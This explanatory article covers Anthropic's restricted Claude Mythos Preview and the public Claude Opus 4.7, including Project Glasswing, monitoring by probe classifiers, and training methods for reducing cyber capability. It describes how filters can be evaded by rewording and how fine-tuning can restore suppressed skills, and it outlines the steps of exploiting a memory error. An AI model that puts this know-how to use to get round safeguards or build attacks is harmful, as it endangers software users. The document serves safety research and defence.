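# Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview: a public model held below a restricted one in cyber capability

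## The two releases of April 2026

Anthropic announced two large language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, nine days apart in April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview, the stronger of the two, only to selected organisations, largely because the model was so good at finding and attacking weaknesses in software. It released Opus 4.7 to the public, and said it had tried during training to limit that model's skill at the same kind of work. The journalist Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, could not remember another developer setting out to weaken one of its own frontier models.

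### From a flaw to a patch

On 7 April, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use, in OpenBSD. This operating system has a reputation for tight security and runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely.

To bring down a firewall, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code that uses a vulnerability. For the OpenBSD flaw, that would be a program that connects to the machine in a way that crashes it. Mythos Preview built a more elaborate exploit for the Linux kernel, the software at the core of most of the world's servers. It found several vulnerabilities and chained them together so that someone with ordinary user access could take complete control of the machine.

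A zero-day is a vulnerability that a program's maintainers (the people who look after its code) do not know about, so no fix for it exists. The OpenBSD flaw stopped being a zero-day when Anthropic reported it to the maintainers, who then issued a patch, a correction that protects each machine once its owner installs it. Many of the other flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched on 7 April. For these, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a short string computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the text, but it lets the company prove later what it knew at the time.

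Defenders and attackers do much the same work up to the point of attack. A maintainer has to find flaws before fixing them, and an intruder looks for the same flaws to get in. Defenders also routinely write exploits, to show that a flaw is real and how much damage it could do. Work that serves both sides in this way is called dual use. A request to a model to find the holes in a piece of code may read the same whoever sends it, which makes it hard to allow defensive work while stopping attackers.

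Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that the abilities that make the model valuable for defence could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. Anthropic publishes a system card with a model to report the results of capability and safety tests. Other developers publish them too, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines them as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. The card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not making generally available. System cards supply much of the public evidence about both models. They include some results from outside testers, but the developer writes them and decides what to include.

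### From 7 to 16 April

Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. Signs of unusual strength had appeared during training, and the company held the model back for a 24-hour review, its first, to check that it would not damage internal systems. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about a dozen large companies and foundations, and over 40 other organisations, access to it for defensive security work. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published the same day, Willison (2026) pointed out that this was not a release in the usual sense. He also noted that Mythos is a general-purpose model, like Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had built a better all-round model that was also better at hacking, rather than a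 specialised hacking tool.

Anthropic had already described its plan for the second release in the announcement of 7 April. It did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted its customers eventually to have what it called Mythos-class models, meaning models at about that level of capability. For that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It would launch them first with "an upcoming Claude Opus model" that did not pose the same level of risk. The next Opus, not yet named, would therefore serve as a trial for the safeguards. Anthropic did not mention any plan to reduce that model's cyber skill in training until it released the model.

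Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April, just over two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic offered it in all its own products, through its developer API, and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The same input could still cost more than with Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently and can need up to 1.35 times as many. Glasswing participants would pay five times Opus 4.7's rates for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out.

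Anthropic presented Opus 4.7 as an upgrade for difficult programming work, with sharper vision and a tendency to check its own output. Most of the release announcement did not concern security. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* pointed out that, oddly for a launch, the company's own chart showed Opus 4.7 beating Opus 4.6 and rival models from OpenAI and Google on a number of tests but falling short of Mythos Preview, which most readers could not buy.

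### What Anthropic said about cyber capability

Anthropic made its cyber claims about Opus 4.7 in one short paragraph. It wrote that the model's cyber capabilities "are not as advanced as those of Mythos Preview", and added in brackets that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It also said the model came with automatic safeguards to detect and block requests that indicated "prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity uses".

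Anyone with access to both models can check Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.7 is behind Mythos Preview in cyber capability, and customers can find out that certain requests are blocked by trying them. The statement about training is much looser. Anthropic said only that it had experimented with efforts to reduce these capabilities "differentially", which means lowering them while trying to leave the model's other skills intact. It did not describe a method, give the size of the effect, or say that the efforts had worked. It also did not claim that the training explains the gap with Mythos Preview, though a reader can easily think so because the parenthetical statement about training opens with "indeed" directly after the comparison.

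Anthropic said that what it learned from real-world use of the safeguards would help it towards its "eventual goal of a broad release of Mythos-class models". A company can test a filter on requests its own staff make up, but it needs real customers to find out how often the filter gets in the way of legitimate work. Mistakes with Opus 4.7 would also do fairly little harm, since any help that slipped through would come from the weaker model. That probably limits what Anthropic could learn from the trial, because determined attackers have less reason to try to get round the safeguards on a weaker model. Security professionals whose legitimate work needed the blocked functions could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.

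### Three different ways to be weaker

Anthropic called Opus 4.7 "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the cyber strength of Mythos Preview as a direct result of its broader capability: a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix that software's vulnerabilities. If that is right, a model that is worse at programming will also be worse at hacking, and some gap in cyber skill between the two models was to be expected even if Anthropic had never targeted that skill in training.

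A developer can also train a model to be worse at one particular skill. That skill would then lag behind the model's other skills, regardless of what a stronger model can do. The best test would be to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the intervention, but outsiders don't have one. The next best comparison is with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, worked through the 232-page system card and judged Opus 4.7 to be ahead of Opus 4.6 in general capability but about level with it in cyber. A successful reduction would produce this pattern, but so would an upgrade that happened to improve skills of little use to a hacker, or cyber tests too easy to tell the two models apart.

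Filtering leaves the model's skill intact. A separate detector monitors the traffic and blocks some requests, and the same model can answer those requests in full for professionals whose block Anthropic has lifted. Anyone who finds a wording that the detector misses therefore gets the model's full capability. Bathgate likewise complained in April that hiding capabilities behind refusals is never a guaranteed way to keep them from bad actors. Training a skill away leaves less for bad actors to exploit, at least if the training really removes it, but defenders lose the skill too, and no verification scheme can restore it.

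The sections that follow treat these three separately, but much of the press in April combined them. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had worked to reduce the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7 "relative to Mythos Preview", which merges the comparison with the training experiment and makes the whole gap look deliberate. The Decoder put the training and the filters under one heading about deliberate throttling. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Releases Opus 4.7, Not as ‘Broadly Capable’ as Mythos AI* went further and said that Anthropic had reduced the power of its models before, with Claude Haiku in late 2025. Haiku is weaker overall because it is built to be fast and inexpensive, so its weakness is not evidence that Anthropic removed any skill.

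Bathgate did distinguish the training from the filters, but still concluded that Anthropic was "saving its best cyber performance for Mythos". That fairly describes who could buy which model, but it assumes too much about why Opus 4.7 was weaker, because the model may never have had such performance to give up. Readers may already have been inclined to believe in deliberate weakening. According to Axios, users had complained for weeks that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of scaling it back to save money or to free computing power for Mythos. Anthropic denied making any changes in order to move computing power to other projects.

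By December 2026 both models have successors. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Mythos Preview as deprecated since 9 June, meaning that it still runs but the company no longer recommends it, and gives no retirement date yet. Opus 4.7 remains fully supported, with Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 after it. A Mythos-class model is also on general release. According to Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when Fable's safeguards flag a query, a less capable model often answers instead. The safeguards therefore account for the difference in what users can do with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. General capability,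 training and filtering could all have contributed to the difference between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and Anthropic did not say in its April announcement how much each contributed.

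## Why Mythos Preview was restricted and who could use it

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview so that the people who maintain important software could use it first. It argued that the model could find and exploit serious flaws with little human help, and that other developers would soon have models that could do the same. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision did not stem from a requirement of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which governs how it assesses dangerous capabilities.

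### The case for giving it to defenders first

The evidence for the first part of this argument comes mainly from Anthropic's own Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models can do in areas such as security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and giving the model a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability in this program". The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report with steps for reproducing anything it found. To avoid repeatedly finding the same bug, the researchers ran many copies of the model on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy then judged whether each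 reported flaw was real and worth attention. In almost every successful case, nobody intervened after the first prompt.

Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This probably matters more for judging the risk of misuse than anything the specialists achieved, because it suggests that people who could never write an exploit could get one by asking. The evidence is anecdotal, though, because Carlini and colleagues don't say how many such attempts failed.

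Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits than its ability to find bugs. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues) called exploit-writing "one of our primary motivations" for avoiding a general release. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, was already good at finding flaws but almost never managed to build an exploit by itself. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write better exploits, and that the skill came with the model's general improvement.

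If they are right, any company that builds an equally good programming model will also get the hacking skill, whether it wants it or not. That makes the second part of the argument plausible, though Anthropic's estimates of the time available have varied. On 5 May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that other AI labs were one to three months behind and Chinese models perhaps six to 12, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question…*. Four weeks later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected "many other AI companies" to have such models within six to 12 months. The shorter estimate looks more accurate for the leading rival, OpenAI. Lichtenberg noted that it had already released GPT-5.5, which did almost as well as Mythos Preview when the UK government tested its ability to carry out a complete attack.

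Carlini and colleagues expect language models to benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders will be able to fix bugs before new code ships. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Some people feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves. In the short run, the researchers think attackers could come out ahead "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models".

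The short-run concern is partly practical. Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and many machines go unpatched for weeks. Mythos Preview could write an exploit on its own, given only a known flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. Skilled researchers had usually needed days or weeks for each bug. The model took less than a day, at a cost of under $2,000, to produce one attack that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. Defenders therefore need a head start long enough to install the fixes as well as write them.

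### Three of the flaws

The OpenBSD flaw was in the code that handles network data arriving out of order. A receiving computer can tell the sender which pieces have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998, but its code did not fully check the numbers in these messages. The missing check and a second mistake let a carefully made message put the system into a state that should have been impossible, which crashed the machine. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

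Willison found the patch on OpenBSD's public list of corrections. It was dated 25 March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. He traced it to the changed line and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. His check confirms that the bug was real and that the maintainers thought it worth fixing. He could not confirm from the public record how much of the work the model had done alone.

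The flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to read and write video, was 16 years old. FFmpeg keeps a table of which part of a video frame each block belongs to, and marks unassigned blocks with a number that no real part was supposed to have. An abnormal video could contain so many parts that one of them received that number, and FFmpeg would then write to memory it should not. The original mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it exploitable in principle. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported on 7 April that the maintainers had patched it. The discovery is better evidence of how well the model reads code than of how dangerous the model is, since, according to Carlini and colleagues, the flaw was not of critical severity and would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

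A third flaw was still unpatched on 7 April, so the researchers did not name the product. The flaw was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart when they run on the same hardware. A malicious customer could use it to write into the underlying machine's memory. Mythos Preview could not produce a functional exploit for this flaw either.

None of these three flaws gave an attacker control of a computer. The case for withholding the model depends more on attacks Anthropic described elsewhere in the post, such as one on the FreeBSD operating system that gave full control to someone who had not logged in. Outsiders could check few of the model's other findings in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

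### Members and terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Together they make or maintain much of the world's most widely used software and hardware, and Anthropic justified choosing them by saying that their systems represent "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". Some had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations, describing them only as ones that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source.

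The terms of access limited members to cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on their own systems). They could also scan open-source software. In return, partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

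Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If other searches cost about as much as the OpenBSD search, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 of them. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The cash was for maintainers, who have to deal with the resulting bug reports whether or not they can use the model.

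### Monitoring without blocking

Members could ask Mythos Preview for things that Anthropic planned to block in a public model. Anthropic monitored their use with probe classifiers, which read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and flag signs of misuse. The classifiers covered three categories. Prohibited use, such as developing a computer worm, is almost never innocent. High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, has some legitimate purposes but could do significant harm. Ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is common and mostly benign.

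Anthropic intended to block the first category, and in many or most cases the second, in general-release models with strong cyber skills. For Glasswing members, it did not block any of the three categories when a detector flagged them. It explained that the release was small and targeted, and that trusted defenders needed to use the model freely. Defenders also write exploits, so a filter that blocked exploit-writing would have made the model much less useful to them.

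Protection against misuse therefore depended heavily on vetting members. An alarm could help Anthropic act quickly against a dishonest employee or an intruder using a member's account, but it would not stop the model from answering in the meantime. That risk seems reasonable with about 50 large organisations that have their own security teams, but it gets harder to accept as the membership grows.

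### The expansion of June 2026

Anthropic nevertheless wanted more members. In the spring, according to Claw Times, the Trump administration formally opposed extending access beyond about 50 organisations, citing security risks and limited computing resources. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly quadrupling the membership. It said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but did not mention any earlier disagreement.

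The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that Anthropic admitted the first group had not represented well. Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code a large number of other organisations, including governments, rely on.

Anthropic gave two criteria for choosing members. A successful attack on a member's code had to be potentially catastrophic, and for most members the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before access. The company did not say in the announcement how it made the estimate, what the security requirements were, or which organisations it had turned down. The first criterion favours suppliers with many users over places where an attack would hurt fewer people very badly, so a company that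 writes software for thousands of hospitals might qualify even though a single hospital would not.

Even 200 members was a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers that Anthropic expected would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. It named further infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers as its next priorities. On 6 October it announced that existing Glasswing members would move into the Specialized Access tier of an enlarged Cyber Verification Program and have access to newer models.

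### Was it publicity?

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, was among the sharpest critics. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he reported that the model had found exactly one vulnerability in curl and called the April announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Within a week of the launch, the security writer Bruce Schneier had described it in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* as "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points uncritically. He also said the security company Aisle had replicated the published findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus bet that things were probably not as bad as Anthropic said, though he had not been able to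 try the model.

Schneier thought the danger was real. He accepted that the new models write effective exploits without human involvement, and pointed out that an AI can find a flaw more easily than it can find one and turn it into an attack. Aisle's result therefore weakens Anthropic's claims about finding bugs much more than its claims about exploiting them, and the company was mainly worried about exploits. Carlini and colleagues had themselves told defenders without access that existing public models could probably find hundreds of vulnerabilities.

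In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic had shown the public only a "highlight reel". Security contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Schneier and Lie noted that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. If Mythos Preview did this often, skilled people would still have to sort through its output, and it would be less useful to a novice attacker.

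Carlini and colleagues could partly answer the concern about false alarms. Most of their examples involved errors in how programs use memory, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. They had found no false positives in FFmpeg, and all 112 Firefox bugs they had sent Mozilla from the earlier Opus 4.6 were real. But the tool cannot confirm mistakes in a program's logic, and Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe findings rather than a random sample, so the overall rate of false alarms remained unknown in April, as Schneier and Lie had said.

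Willison made the best-known case for the restriction from outside Anthropic. He granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was justified here. He checked the OpenBSD patch and relied on accounts from people with no obvious reason to promote the company. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong or poor, but that real findings had begun to arrive about a month before he spoke. Stenberg had described a flood of reports, many of them really good, that took up hours of his day. Willison concluded that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

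His witnesses were mostly talking about models already in public use. They support the view that AI had become a serious tool for finding vulnerabilities, but they could not say how much worse a public Mythos Preview would have made things. Stenberg's two statements are therefore compatible, since he could be receiving good reports from many AI tools and still doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional.

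### Was it computing power?

In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, suggested commercial reasons for the restriction. He observed that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing models, and any capacity it gave to Mythos Preview would be unavailable to other customers. Opening the model to subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee would have made the shortage much worse, whereas a small group of large companies could pay by use and afford a high price.

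Thompson also pointed to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A model that only vetted organisations can use is harder to distil, which helps Anthropic keep its prices up.

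OpenAI cited Thompson in a memo to investors for the suggestion that a lack of computing power may have affected Anthropic's decision, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. The memo also boasted of OpenAI's own larger computing capacity. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers and investors, so its use of the point adds little to Thompson's evidence. Thompson offered these as additional reasons and did not accuse Anthropic of inventing the danger. He supported using Mythos Preview to fix bugs before attackers could find them, and thought it hardly mattered whether this model was a major threat, because a later one would be.

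The shortage of computing power was probably real, and the Trump administration reportedly worried about it too. But it does not explain the form of the restriction very well. Anthropic could have rationed the model by charging a high price and leaving it out of flat-fee subscriptions, without limiting customers to security work or giving away up to $100 million of use. Anthropic may have had mixed motives, since it wrote that the cyber skills were "largely" the reason and that exploit-writing was "one of" the main ones. Without internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have released the model in April with enough computing power.

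### Who should decide?

Schneier and Lie also objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first, a concern that would hold even if Anthropic's motives were entirely good. They argued that the company would inevitably miss some parts, and that the harm would fall on people who never had a say. Still, they called the decision to hold the model back evidence of seriousness, and thought it sensible to start with the largest software vendors.

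Schneier and Lie also thought the choice of members left a gap in specialised fields. Language models do best on material like their training data, which includes popular open-source projects and major browsers. They are likely to do worse on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks' software. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the missing expertise, while defenders in that field had no access to the model. Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists in such fields to have structured access, supported by public or other funding. They also wanted independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures.

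The June expansion addressed part of this by bringing in healthcare, water and power. Wider access also adds risk, because someone at each new member could misuse the model, whose use Anthropic monitors but does not block. In July Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, warned of how much power Mythos gave its users, and Quartz (2026) reported that he compared it to "giving ballistic missiles to individuals". His bank already had access as a launch partner, and hundreds of its employees were working full time on strengthening its systems. In May, according to Banking Dive, he had urged Anthropic to publish more about the model so that others could study the vulnerabilities and prepare.

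In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might be best placed to do this work "in the medium term". The US government was involved that spring, so even then Anthropic was not deciding entirely alone. But in June the company still set the security requirements and estimated whose failure would hurt the most people.

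## Reducing cyber skill during training

In the release announcement, Anthropic wrote only that it had "experimented with efforts" to reduce the cyber skill of Opus 4.7. According to section 3.1 of the system card, in an unofficial Chinese translation (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版*, 2026), Opus 4.7 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 in cyber skill, both in tests and in Anthropic's internal use. Some results were slightly better and others slightly worse. Anthropic wrote that it had expected this, given those efforts during training.

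Because Anthropic also judged Opus 4.7 significantly more capable than Opus 4.6 overall, the remark about expectations suggests that the company expected its efforts to hold back a skill that would otherwise have risen with the rest. If they did, Anthropic stopped the skill from growing rather than removing anything Opus 4.6 could already do.

The card's cyber section does not compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the treatment. Anthropic keeps snapshots of its models from different points in training, so if it applied the treatment late, an earlier snapshot could have served as a rough comparison. The card's training and cyber sections also do not give the method or the size of the effect. Anthropic says it filtered the training data, but it used nearly the same words about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so this is probably a standard description rather than evidence of how it reduced Opus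 4.7's cyber skill.

It is also unclear whether the experiment continued. Opus 4.8 followed six weeks later. In the cyber section of its card, Anthropic reported that the model had slightly stronger cyber skills than Opus 4.7 and did not mention any attempt to reduce them.

### Where a developer can intervene

Training a model like Opus 4.7 has two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer turns it into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

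A developer who wants a model to be bad at hacking can remove text about hacking from the pretraining data or leave hacking tasks out of reinforcement learning. The developer can also try to erase the skill after training, or steer it during training into a set of weights that can then be deleted. It is not known whether Anthropic used one of these methods, combined several, or did something else.

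### Filtering the pretraining text

To filter pretraining data, a developer runs a program that picks out documents on the unwanted subject, then trains the model on what remains. A detailed public experiment with this method concerns biology, not hacking. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without material on dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone tried to teach it. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in the filtering.

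To build the filter, the researchers used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. A small classifier then judged whether each training document containing at least two of these terms was about that subject. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

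The standard test made it hard to measure what the models didn't know. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models scored about the same as chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

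They then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning (further training) the finished models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The filtering was substantially resistant to this, lasting more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training, which usually fail within several hundred steps.

The filtered models could still use information they were given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could therefore open a library of sensitive material to trusted users only. A model that had lost its cyber knowledge might regain some of it this way when helping a verified defender, though reading about exploits is not the same as having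 practice writing them.

These results may carry over only partly to hacking. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It seems to work poorly for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which need no particular facts. Hacking requires some precise knowledge, such as the quirks of one browser's memory management, but much of it is reasoning about code, which a model can learn from any good programming text. A list of terms for filtering out memory attacks would include words like "pointer" and "overflow", which ordinary programmers use all the time. A coding model can also usually read the program it is working on, and with a search tool it could look up other facts it needs.

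O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker trying to reverse the filtering would struggle to get good training material, since the biology dataset and its tests had cost over $200,000 to make. Material on software flaws is much easier to find, because developers publish patches and researchers write up their exploits. The researchers also used small models and tested them on questions with short answers, not on long tasks with tools. Their results make filtering a plausible method for a company like Anthropic, but they do not show how it would affect a model that is strong at programming.

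### Erasing the skill or isolating it

Removing a skill from a trained model is called unlearning. The developer uses two sets of examples, one of what the model should lose and one of what it should keep. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer trains small add-on weights in several layers of the network. On the first set, these weights push the model's activations in a direction unrelated to the original one, which disrupts its processing of the subject. On the second set, the weights keep the activations close to what they were.

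O'Brien and colleagues found circuit breaking and filtering about equally good in ordinary tests. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also made models do badly on the biology questions when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly restored the suppressed knowledge in those models, while the filtered models still lacked it. Using both methods together gave the best protection, but no defense held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the biology texts and also put the answers in the prompt.

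One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a capability without removing it. This is a serious problem for a model that anyone can download and retrain, but it matters less for Opus 4.7 because customers don't get its weights. Anthropic could still accidentally restore the cyber skill if it suppressed it and then trained the model further in programming.

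Because of the same fragility, fine-tuning can help test whether a skill is gone or only hidden. Anthropic could fine-tune a copy of Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks and measure how quickly it improved. If it caught up with an untreated model after a few hundred steps, the earlier training had probably only hidden the skill. Slow progress would suggest that the model had to learn the skill from the beginning. Outsiders would learn much more from this test than from a low test score, which looks the same in either case.

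O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false facts about biology, which Anthropic researchers had shown could work on a smaller scale. They had Claude rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the altered documents into the later part of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. False facts would probably be even less effective at limiting hacking, because a model that can run a program soon gets results that contradict them.

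A developer can try to keep a skill separate from the start by confining it to removable weights. The developer labels the texts on the unwanted subject and reserves a small share of the model's weights for them. During training, labelled text changes only the reserved weights, while other text changes the rest. The developer then deletes the reserved weights, which should remove the knowledge. In principle, a single training run could produce a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for the public, which would suit Anthropic's arrangement well. But the remaining weights will still contain whatever the model can learn about hacking from unlabelled programming text.

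### Fixing a memory error and exploiting it

All these methods need a boundary between the skill to remove and the skills to keep. Hacking may not be clearly separable from other coding skills if Mythos Preview's cyber strength came from its general coding ability, as Anthropic believes.

Suppose a program receives messages over a network and copies each one into a space in memory with room for 100 characters. The programmer forgot to check the length, so a longer message overwrites whatever the program keeps next to that space. The table lists what a maintainer has to do to fix this error and what an attacker has to do to exploit it.

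| Step | To fix the error | To exploit the error |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the message through the code | Needed | Needed |
| Notice that nothing checks its length | Needed | Needed |
| Build a message that makes the program crash | Usual, to confirm the flaw | Usual, as a starting point |
| Work out what the extra characters overwrite | Useful, to judge how serious the flaw is | Needed |
| Add a length check and test that normal messages still work | Needed | Not needed |
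| Turn the damage into control over what the program writes, and where | Rarely needed | Needed |
| Get past the system's built-in protections | Rarely needed | Needed |
| Make the program carry out the attacker's instructions | Rarely needed | Needed |

The maintainer and the attacker share the first four steps. A model that could no longer do them would be bad at repairing software and at avoiding such errors in its own code. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep these skills. On the day it released Opus 4.7, it launched a command in Claude Code, its programming tool, that reviews code changes and flags bugs. Customers would soon notice if the model had become worse at that.

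The last three steps are therefore the obvious target for a differential reduction, because ordinary programmers almost never need them, although defenders sometimes do. These steps require some specialised knowledge that a developer could try to filter out of the training data or make the model unlearn. But they also require the model to track a program's state exactly, form a theory about why an attempt failed, and try again, perhaps dozens of times. Programmers do the same when they hunt for a difficult bug, and Anthropic was trying to improve Opus 4.7 at this sort of long, demanding work.

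Reducing cyber skill too broadly makes the model worse at programming. If the developer targets only specialised knowledge, the model may work out much of it again from its general understanding of code, especially when it can run experiments. This seems more likely in a strong model, which has more general skill to draw on.

### Not teaching the skill: Claude Opus 5

Leaving cyber tasks out of reinforcement learning is the simplest of the four methods. The developer drops the practice tasks that reward the model for finding or exploiting vulnerabilities and trains on the rest. The model gets no direct practice at hacking, but it still practices programming a great deal, and the method does not prevent any hacking ability that carries over from that.

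Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, suggests that much of a model's general improvement carries over to cyber skill. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any such skill probably came from general improvement. Even so, the model was much better at hacking than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own tests with the safeguards turned off. The table also includes Mythos 5, the stronger model that Anthropic used for comparison.

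| Test result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw that crashes the program | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took control of the program | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

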